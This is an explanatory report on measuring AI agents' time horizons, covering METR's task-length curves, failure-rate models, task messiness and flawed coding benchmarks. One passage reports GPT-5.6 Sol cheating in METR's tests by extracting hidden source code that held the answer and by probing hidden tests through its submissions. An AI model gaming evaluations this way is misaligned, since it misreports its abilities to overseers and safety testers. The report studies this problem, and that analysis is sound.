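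The predictions were scored in four ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. A prediction of 70% scores 0.09 if the AI system succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, so lower scores are better. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores specifically measure how good the 50% and 80% horizons are. Each score was calculated with three different weightings of large task families, giving 12 comparisons.

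Both of the new models scored better than the straight line in all 12. All 12 use the same tasks and results, so they are not independent evidence, and for most AI systems the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. It was largest for systems with horizons of roughly 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the period of GPT-4. The new estimates of these systems' horizons differ substantially from METR's, and some lie outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest systems, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions. The flat stretch therefore affects estimates of past AI progress more than estimates of recent systems' horizons.

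Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who publishes time horizons also publish two plots. The first shows each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI, with the curve f drawn through the points. A reference line shows the slope at which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. It rises 0.71 standard deviations of difficulty per standard deviation of log time, because a correlation of 0.71 gives an R² of 0.5. Human time is a good predictor where the curve is at least as steep as this line. METR's tasks meet this standard overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

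The second plot has one line for each of seven human times, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Each line shows how the predicted chance of success at tasks of that length has risen with successive AI systems. If the lines are far apart, an AI system's chance of success varies a lot with human time. The lines are well separated, except those for 4 and 15 minutes, which almost touch.

### What a horizon measures

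Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with the abilities from their second model. An ability summarises how well a system does across all the tasks, without converting that into human time. The rescaled abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They matched METR's horizons better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did.

METR's figures are a good measure of general ability on these tasks, even where they are a poor estimate of the task length at which a system succeeds half the time. A critic had earlier made a related point in the online debate, showing that he could reproduce the steady growth in horizons using only each model's overall success rate and the distribution of task lengths. His method would give two models with the same overall success rate the same horizon, even if one solved the long tasks and failed the short ones while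 the other did the opposite.

The evidence that AI masters short tasks before long ones therefore comes from the fall in its success rate as human time increases, not from the growth in METR's horizons in itself. The fall is strong over the whole range of human times, moderate above one minute, and almost absent between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Above 16 hours

The relationship is still unknown for very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no reason to expect the nearly straight line to continue beyond the current range, and that the curve could flatten again or become steeper. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable because there are too few long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. With so few, one more success or failure can greatly change a strong model's horizon.

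Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such runs:

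| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

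Each way of scoring the runs in which a model cheated has a different problem. Counting cheating as failure probably makes the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success makes the horizon too long, because a model that copies a hidden answer to an eight-hour task has not done eight hours of work. How hard it is to cheat depends on how well the designers protected the answer, which has little to do with how long the task takes a person. Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. It may also bias the result upwards, if the model cheated mostly on tasks that it could not otherwise solve.

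METR instead had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and the long-term trend in AI abilities. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks.

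## Why longer tasks are harder for AI

Tasks that take people longer may be harder for AI because they contain more steps at which something can go wrong. They also tend to need more knowledge and planning, so length may only be a proxy for other kinds of difficulty. Testing AI on tasks that are long but simple, or short but hard, could help distinguish these two explanations.

### A chain of steps

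In the simplest account, a task is a chain of n steps. An AI system has the same chance ε of getting each step wrong, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chances of getting each step right multiply:

success = (1 − ε)^n

With a 1% chance of error per step, an AI system succeeds 90% of the time over 10 steps, 50% over 69 steps and 37% over 100. Halving the error rate doubles the number of steps it can complete half the time, from 69 to 138.

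Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, apply the same idea to tokens, the pieces of words that language models write one at a time. They assume every token has to be right, so the chance of failing a short question is roughly the number of tokens times the error rate per token. They estimate that halving that chance takes about 90 times as much computing power in training. This calculation leaves out that a model can often correct a mistake it notices. If an AI system corrects 90% of its errors, its effective error rate is ten times lower and it can complete a chain about ten times as long.

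At the University of Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human time. If each step takes a person d minutes, a task of t minutes has t/d steps, and success is (1 − ε)^(t/d). Writing h for the task length at which this equals one half gives

success = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and h is both the AI system's half-life and its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

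The formula needs only one number per AI system, while METR's logistic curve needs two. Ord judged by eye that the formula fitted METR's results about as well as the curve did. He took this as indirect evidence that tasks really are chains of subtasks and that AI agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### Testing the constant failure rate

If the failure rate is constant, a system's 50% horizon should be about three times its 80% horizon. The chance of success on a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, and this equals 0.8 when t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. But Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon. Ord knew that the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about four (59 minutes against 15) and thought the difference from the predicted ratio was within the margin of error.

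The measured ratio is also sensitive to a few failures on easy tasks. METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, which reduced the ratio from around ten to a little over four. Errors in the recorded human times also make 80% horizons look too short. The gap between three and five is therefore some, but not strong, evidence against a constant rate.

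A Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, allows the failure rate to change:

success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The failure rate per minute falls as t increases if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon. For k = 0.7, the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, which is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found. At that k, the failure rate is about half as high at 100 minutes as at 10.

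These are the predictions for a system with a 50% horizon of one hour, with the logistic curve from the earlier worked example for comparison:

| Human completion time | Constant rate | Weibull, k = 0.7 | Logistic, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 98% | 94% | 95% |
| 12 minutes | 87% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| 10 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 12% |

In a blog post, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's data. The Weibull shape parameter k was below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. Stronger models had a lower failure rate at every task length, but k did not change consistently with ability. It was about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. Hamilton suggests that people are better than models at correcting their errors, so someone who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later.

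Those fits persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fit better for seven models and METR's logistic curve fit better for seven others, and METR found that the two predicted results on new task families about equally well. Their predictions differ for very easy and very hard tasks. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic curve's estimate, and the data do not show which is right.

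### Mixing easy and hard tasks

Hamilton's curves compare success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. In such a comparison, the failure rate can appear to fall even if it is constant within every task, and nobody observed these AI systems becoming more reliable partway through a task.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are of a hard kind, on which an AI system has a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are of an easy kind, on which its half-life is 1,000 minutes. Its failure rate is 6.9% per minute on every hard task and 0.07% on every easy one, from beginning to end. An analyst who cannot tell the two kinds apart sees only the pooled results:

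| Human completion time | Success on hard kind | Success on easy kind | Pooled success | Apparent failure rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 99.9% | 97% | 3.4% |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% | 2.4% |
| 30 minutes | 13% | 98% | 55% | 0.8% |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 93% | 47% | 0.08% |

The apparent failure rate falls more than fortyfold. By 100 minutes, the system fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes are almost all on easy tasks, where extra length reduces success only slightly. When the tasks are pooled, the 50% horizon is 49 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, a ratio of nearly seven, compared with three for easy or hard tasks alone.

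Ord had foreseen this problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also raised it about people, whose success rate falls much more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts. METR's contractors had a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of success on a 12-hour task (Ord gives 6%, an arithmetic slip). They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Pooling contractors of different ability could produce this gap even if each had a constant failure rate, so the low k for people does not show that they recover from errors better than AI does.

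Zhao (2026) proves the footnote's point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. If the 80% horizon on a model's fitted logistic curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of constant failure rates reproduces the curve exactly. Tasks on which the failure rate rises as the AI system works can also produce the same curve. In Zhao's model, a Weibull fit with k = 0.7 across tasks shows only that k within each task is at least 0.7. Hamilton's fits are therefore good evidence against one constant rate shared by all tasks, but they don't show how the failure rate changes within a task, so Ord's revised conclusion goes further than they support.

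### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task can show how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which the curve of success rate against task length does not. If every 10-minute task were equally hard for an AI system, its chance of succeeding twice in two runs of a task would be the square of its chance of succeeding in a single run. If the system always solved some 10-minute tasks and never solved the others, the two chances would be equal.

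Zhao's test compares success in two runs of a task with success in one run of a longer task. To succeed twice at a 10-minute task, a system must work for 20 minutes without failing, just as it must to succeed once at a 20-minute task. In the mixture above, both have a 62% chance. If failure rates are constant within tasks, the chance of succeeding in both runs at any length should therefore equal the chance of succeeding in one run at twice that length, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the chances are equal when the single task is more than twice as long, the failure rate falls during a task, and if they are equal when it is less than twice as long, the rate rises.

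Zhao applied this test to METR's results on its original and enlarged sets of tasks. One version of the test used only pairs of runs started at least an hour apart, to avoid runs that failed together because of a shared technical fault. For the five strongest models in the older set, two runs of a one-hour task both succeeded about as often as one run of a 71- to 81-minute task, far short of the 120 minutes that a constant rate predicts. All five confidence intervals excluded a constant or falling rate. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model in any of the main analyses.

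The newer set gives a weaker result. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs started at different times, and three of those five showed a rising rate. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten models showed a rising rate. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports having checked the mathematics, much of which AI assistants did.

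Even the result for the older set has two possible explanations. AI systems may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, for example because early errors cause later ones. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a failure rate that rises from step to step, but it projects 42% success over eight steps from an average reliability of 61% per step, and multiplying 61% by itself over eight steps gives only 2%. Alternatively, longer tasks may also be of a harder kind, in which case difficulty can grow faster than length even if the failure rate stays constant within each task. Zhao points out that METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because METR never observed the same task at several lengths.

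Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task mostly give the same result, so random slips explain only part of AI failure.

### Length as a stand-in for difficulty

Hamilton notes that human time and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in METR's data. A task that takes an expert eight hours may require rare knowledge or a plan that stays consistent over many decisions. It may also be less similar to the model's training data, because people publish fewer complete records of long projects than answers to short questions. These causes are plausible but unconfirmed, because comparing short and long tasks cannot separate their effects from the effect of length itself.

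The failures that Kwa and colleagues examined fit neither account neatly. They read the records of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already failed, but o1 did so only twice. This supports the idea that recovery from errors matters, and suggests that models have become better at it. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failed runs, and planned badly or chose the wrong tool in another 6. These failures don't obviously fit the idea that a slip is equally likely at any minute. The comparison is also slightly biased against o1, because its failures were on harder tasks.

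Checking 720 invoices by hand against a list of prices is a long but repetitive task that takes a person six hours at 30 seconds per invoice. For an AI system with a half-life of one hour, Ord's original formula gives a 1.6% chance of checking them all without an error. If longer tasks are harder only because they tend to require more knowledge and planning, the system should do almost as well on this list as on a much shorter one, since the last invoice requires nothing new. A fair test would have to stop the system from writing a short program to do the checking, because that would turn hundreds of steps into a few. In that case, the chain account might still be right about the AI system's own steps, but human minutes would be a bad way to count them.

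The predictions reverse for a five-minute puzzle that depends on one insight. The half-life formula gives the same system a 94% chance of solving it. On the rival account, the system may fail every time if the insight is unlike anything it has learned. Ord himself mentions cases of both types. AI fails some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and it quickly does rote mathematics that would take people extremely long. The risk of failure per minute of human work also varies between fields. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models perceive screens poorly.

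A safety tester would choose different precursor tasks under the two accounts. If failure depended only on task length, any two-hour task in the same field would give about the same warning of a 20-hour one. But suppose the 20-hour task is hard because it needs particular knowledge or a long plan. Then a two-hour task that needs neither could give a warning far too early, and one that needs something even rarer might give no warning.

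## Task features that make AI do worse than human time predicts

AI agents fail some tasks far more often than others that take people just as long. METR has linked part of the difference to what it calls messiness, which includes features such as unclear feedback and scarce resources. A faulty automatic grading test can also make an easy task look impossible for AI.

### METR's messiness score

Kwa and colleagues read the records of agents' runs and noticed that agents struggled when they had no easy way to check their work. Two of the hardest tasks for their length, "blackbox" and "symbolic regression", involve guessing a hidden function, and an agent can't freely try inputs until the pattern is obvious. Agents also tended to assume they already knew what to do. In one task, the instructions mentioned a manual for an unfamiliar programming interface, but even successful agents typically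 began by guessing the commands and read the manual only after an error.

To find out how much such features matter, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 that they expected to be typical of real work and to affect AI success. They fall into roughly five groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Resources and mistakes | Limited resources; hard to return to the starting point; irreversible mistakes |
| Surroundings | Changing environment; unclear causes; opponents that exploit weaknesses; real-time coordination |
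| Goals and feedback | Scoring not fully automatic; scoring rules not fully stated; unstated requirements for a useful result; no provided way to check an answer |
| Origin and novelty | Real-life source; novel situation; need to seek information |
| Self-change | Agent must modify itself or its tools; agent must improve its own general abilities |

A task has limited resources if success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot easily replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. It allows irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the work that permanently lowers the achievable score. Feedback is unclear if the task supplies no way to check an answer before submission and the agent would have to put real effort into checking it. A task requires real-time coordination if the agent must keep pace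 with other agents or services, or manage several processes at once. A situation is novel if an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty. A task has a real-life source if it represents or comes from a real problem and nobody has cut it down to an easier part.

Two METR contractors and one researcher marked each feature as present or absent in the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of features present, regardless of how much each one affects the work. Some of the definitions require labellers to guess what a person would do.

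Most of the tasks were tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues think that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR's tasks are tidy partly for practical reasons. A program grades every task, and few tasks penalize a single mistake, because that would have made timing people more expensive. An agent can also do every task by typing text, so the trouble AI has with reading screens doesn't affect the results.

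### What a point of messiness costs

Kwa and colleagues found that each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points relative to the rate expected from a task's length. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251). The reader who reanalysed METR's data found that length alone explains about 48% of the variation within HCAST, so the two together would explain roughly 60%.

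Two tasks that each take a person 30 minutes can score very differently, as two invented examples show. The first is to fix a bug in a real program, with a test that shows when the fix works. It scores 1 because it comes from real life. The second is to find out why a live website slows down at irregular times, without access to its logs or any way to check the diagnosis. It scores 6. It also comes from real life, the website changes on its own, and the agent can't easily tell whether its own actions changed the site's speed. The agent also has to gather information, can't verify its answer, and has to work under an unusual constraint, the missing logs.

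If AI solves 50% of 30-minute tasks of average messiness, its expected success rate on the program task, which is 2.2 points tidier than average, is 18 percentage points higher, at 68%. The website task is 2.8 points messier than average, so the expected success rate is 23 percentage points below 50%, at 27%.

With METR's shortest questions excluded, average success falls by 7.6 percentage points each time human time doubles. One point of messiness therefore lowers success about as much as doubling a task's length. Five points lower it by about 40 percentage points, as much as making the task 40 times longer. On this estimate, the website task is as hard for AI as a tidy task that takes a person 20 hours. The straight line is only a rough guide, because if length predicted a success rate of 20%, a messiness score of 6 would bring the prediction below zero.

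Kwa and colleagues warn that they chose the messiness features partly because they had seen models struggle with them. This choice probably exaggerates the effect of messiness for the models they tested, and the messiness score may predict less well for models released much later.

Messy tasks also tend to be longer, and METR has very few short tasks with a high messiness score. This biases the estimate in the opposite direction, because the success rate expected from a task's length already reflects the usual messiness of tasks that long. The 8.1 points therefore leave out part of the effect, and some of the fall in AI success on longer tasks is due to messiness rather than length.

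Making a task messier does not always make it harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a set of documents and gave the files and folders meaningless names. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", although the file was called "ARA report", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The new instructions just told it to look through the folder, so it searched more widely. The experiment covers only one task and about a hundred runs, and the new instructions probably mattered more than the file names.

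### Whether the messier half is the realistic half

Kwa and colleagues divided the tasks into a tidier and a messier half. Models did worse on the messier tasks throughout, but improved at a similar pace on both halves. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

That rise is about as large as the gap between the two invented tasks, so at the same pace AI would reach a given success rate on the website task more than two years after reaching it on the program task. A tidy precursor can therefore give warning of a messy dangerous task even if both take people the same time, but a messy precursor could fail to give warning of a tidy dangerous task.

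Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's main result should have been the messier half, where no model succeeded on more than 30% of tasks. METR uses messiness to describe how its tasks differ from hard real-world work. Witkin adds that the study would have had much less impact if METR had publicised the 30% figure instead of the growing time horizons.

The 30% figure is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-hour horizon can do an hour of ordinary professional work. The figure may even be too high, since METR's messiest tasks still score lower for messiness than a research paper would. But messier tasks are also longer on average, and AI would do worse on them for that reason alone. Messy tasks are also not necessarily realistic. Only one of the 16 features concerns whether a task comes from real life, and a guessing game with a penalty for each probe can score higher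 than an ordinary repair to a real program. Witkin's point is also about the level of success. AI made similar gains on the messier and less messy halves of the tasks, which suggests that using messier tasks would have changed METR's trend much less than the success level.

The figure is also old. The strongest model in the study, o3, had a horizon of only 110 minutes, and newer models have longer ones. But those longer horizons were measured on mostly tidy tasks, so they don't show that newer models can cope with messy tasks. More direct evidence comes from two studies in which METR had people review code that automatic tests had already graded.

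### Automatic tests and human reviewers

For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, which is close to what its one-hour horizon predicts. METR then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand and found that none could be merged into the project without substantial further work.

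Four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. Human time therefore predicted fairly well whether the code would work, but hardly at all whether the project could use it. The sample is small, METR's own staff reviewed the solutions, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

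The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and uses actual maintainers as reviewers. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 solutions by five AI models and 47 human solutions that the projects had previously accepted, without being told who wrote each one. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency. The adjusted rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the models' pass rates on automatic tests.

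METR also calculated time horizons from both sets of results:

| Model | 50% horizon by automatic tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The models' ranking also depends on the grader. GPT-5 ranks second when automatic tests grade the code but ties for last when maintainers do, and METR found GPT-5's code much weaker in quality than code from Anthropic's models. The time horizons are rough because they rely on annotators' time estimates and many fall outside the range of task lengths that SWE-bench Verified covers well.

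It is unclear whether AI is improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test results, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. It shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best at their release. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test results. These results neither confirm nor contradict the earlier finding that AI improves equally fast on tidy and messy tasks.

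The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. For some dangerous tasks, the automatic test may be the better standard, since someone breaking into a network only needs code that works, whether or not a maintainer would accept it.

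### Broken tests

Automatic tests can also fail correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required solution details that the description did not specify. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description did not mention.

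One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it takes account of type hints (notes about what kind of data a variable holds). The tests load a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails immediately. Another problem's description covers one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. As a result, models often repaired the described fault and failed on the other two.

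Such problems look like difficulty inversions because the fault affects only the AI results. The human times are annotators' estimates, and nobody had to pass the tests to produce them. Models can therefore all fail a problem estimated to take ten minutes, yet solve a two-hour problem with fair tests. This risk is lower for METR's own tasks because a person completed each one at least once, so the scoring accepts at least one solution.

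The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems (16%) are faulty. If models could solve these only by luck, a model that solved every fair problem would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Broken tests also make human time look like a worse predictor than it is. Suppose AI can solve 90% of short problems and 50% of problems that take humans ten times longer, but broken tests reject every solution to 16% of the problems of each length. The measured success rates would be 76% and 42%, and the success-duration slope would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5.

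Estimates of how common such faults are differ a lot. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, once put the share of flawed problems at 5–10%, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. When METR had maintainers review solutions that had failed the tests, the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only 1 of 27 issues. The conflict with OpenAI's audit is smaller than it seems, because a faulty test does no harm if the solution is wrong anyway, and the maintainers also rejected working code for poor quality.

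Memorised answers can hide these faults. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from later versions of the software. METR's tasks may have a similar problem. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's study and found that 11 consist of tasks with public solutions. A model that has seen the solution can do much better than human time predicts without being any better at new tasks of the same length.

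OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Some faults make tasks look easier than they are. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault the engineers named most often was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.

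Reading the failed runs can show whether a task is hard or broken. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, draws on experience as a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and recommends running a task about five times and checking what the failures have in common. If an agent works out every amount correctly but writes a dollar sign where the test expects a plain number, it has failed only at formatting, which Bercovich calls clerical difficulty. A safety tester who doesn't check for this could mistake a broken precursor task for a hard one and conclude that AI is still far from being able to do the dangerous task.

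## Human time and AI success on ordinary paid work

Human time predicts AI success much less well on written tasks from the wider labour market than on METR's software tasks. The main evidence is a study by Mertens and colleagues in the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which a tenfold increase in human time lowered AI success by only about seven percentage points. Some of this difference probably comes from how the study measured time and success rather than from the work itself.

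### How the MIT study worked

The tasks come from O*NET, a US government database of what people in each occupation do. GPT-4 screened 18,786 of them and kept the 11,768 where it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long with all the information needed to answer it. The results cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks.

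Five models, from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words. Someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation then rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 1 means the work needs redoing from scratch, 4 to 6 means it is useful after editing, and 7 means a manager would accept it as it stands. An 8 means it matches an average worker's output, and a 9 means it is better than that. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as success, which the models achieved in 60% of more than 60,000 ratings, but only 27% of answers got a 9.

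The people who rated the answers also estimated how long each task would take, but nobody was timed doing the tasks. Half the estimates were below 2 hours 45 minutes, and the middle 80% ranged from half an hour to 25 hours. One task estimated at five minutes was to split a restaurant bill three ways, with a happy-hour discount and different taxes on food and alcohol. Another, estimated at one week, was to design a nine-month leadership programme for a manufacturer.

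The figures here come from the July 2026 version of the study. The April 2026 version had a smaller sample and different headline figures.

### A nearly flat curve

The table compares the fitted curve for these workplace tasks with the earlier worked example of METR's curve, for a single model with a one-hour horizon.

| Human completion time | Workplace tasks, all 41 models | METR's curve, one model |
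|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 23% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 4% |

Mertens and colleagues call the pattern METR found a crashing wave, because each improvement in AI turns near-certain failure into near-certain success for a narrow band of task lengths. They call the pattern they found a rising tide, because success improves gradually at every length.

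A time horizon means very little when the curve is this flat. At a slope of 0.27, the 50% horizon is more than 100,000 times the 80% horizon, compared with four to six times in Kwa and colleagues' data. A slight rise in the success rate also looks like a huge gain in task length. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the task length at which the best models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend. They prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

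The average delay between AI reaching a given success rate on short tasks and reaching it on long ones is correspondingly small. For the best models, the log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year and fell by 0.31 for each tenfold increase in task length, so AI reached any given success rate about nine months later on tasks ten times longer. On METR's tasks, where the time horizon has doubled every six or seven months over the long run, the same delay would be 20 to 23 months.

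The occupation a task comes from can matter more for AI success than how long the task takes a person. Models succeeded on 69% of installation, maintenance and repair tasks but only 50% of legal tasks. The overall slope predicts a gap that large for a thousandfold difference in human time, yet the legal tasks were on average only twice as long as the repair tasks. If a tester used success on a short legal task as an early warning for a longer repair task, models could easily succeed on the repair task first.

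The slope also varies between occupations. Mertens and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 job families and found that success clearly declined with task length in half of them, with slopes from 0.14 to 0.39. In the other half, they could not distinguish the slope from zero. Length may still matter in some of these 11 families, because many of the samples are small and nine of the estimates are compatible with the overall slope of 0.27. Healthcare practitioners are a more convincing exception, with more than 5,000 ratings and a slope of only 0.06. No family's slope is close to METR's, even allowing for sampling error.

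Larger models had less of an advantage on longer tasks. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) beat smaller ones by about 10 percentage points on ten-minute tasks but only 6 points on 17-hour tasks. Newer models, by contrast, beat older ones by about the same amount at every task length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training in combining shorter steps.

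### Unequal models and very short tasks

The worked example of METR's curve has a slope of about 2.0, seven times as steep as the 0.27 for workplace tasks. The refit of METR's results has a slope of 1.08, four times as steep as the workplace slope. The refit is probably flatter than the worked example because it pools weak and strong models.

Pooling the models seems to have done little to flatten the MIT curve. The slope was 0.25 when Mertens and colleagues controlled for differences in overall success between models and for the raters' backgrounds. When they fitted a separate curve for each model, few were steeper than the pooled curve, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's.

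Controlling for occupation reduced the slope to 0.17, so task length mattered even less within an occupation than it did overall. Part of the original slope must arise because occupations with longer tasks tend to have lower success rates. Architecture and engineering tasks, for example, averaged 21 hours and had a 55% success rate, while healthcare support tasks averaged 1.3 hours and had a 68% success rate.

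METR's data also include questions that take a few seconds, while O*NET's do not. But when Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

### Errors in the reported times

If people report task lengths inaccurately, some short tasks are recorded as long and vice versa, which flattens the curve. Mertens and colleagues simulated this by assuming a true slope of 1.08 and adding random errors to the reported times. The estimated slope fell to 0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

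This test probably makes measurement error look less important than it is. The simulation treats the reported times as correct and adds errors to them, but the reported times already contain the workers' errors. The true times must therefore vary less than the reported ones, and smaller errors are enough to hide a steep slope. Approximately,

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true log times / variance of reported log times)

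Errors would have to make up three-quarters of the variance in the reported log times to reduce 1.08 to 0.27. Given how widely those times vary, half of them would have to be off by a factor of about 2.4 or more, if both times and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

An error of that size is plausible. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the timed result, which implies a median error of about a factor of 2.1. If the workers' reports were equally accurate, the true slope would be about 0.54, twice the measured one.

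Errors in the reported times are still unlikely to explain the whole difference. If they did, the true times for the middle 80% of tasks would span only a sevenfold range instead of the reported fiftyfold range, which would be surprisingly narrow for 22 job families. METR's times contain errors too, so its true slope is probably also steeper than measured.

### Answers that nobody tried out

METR usually tests whether a program works, while the MIT study relied on raters' judgments of the answers they read. In the restaurant example, a rater can check the totals, and one noticed that a model had twice charged full price for a half-price starter. The leadership programme can't be checked that way, and nobody ran it for nine months to see whether it produced good managers. If raters miss more faults in answers to long tasks, AI will seem to do better on those tasks than it does, and the curve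 will be too flat.

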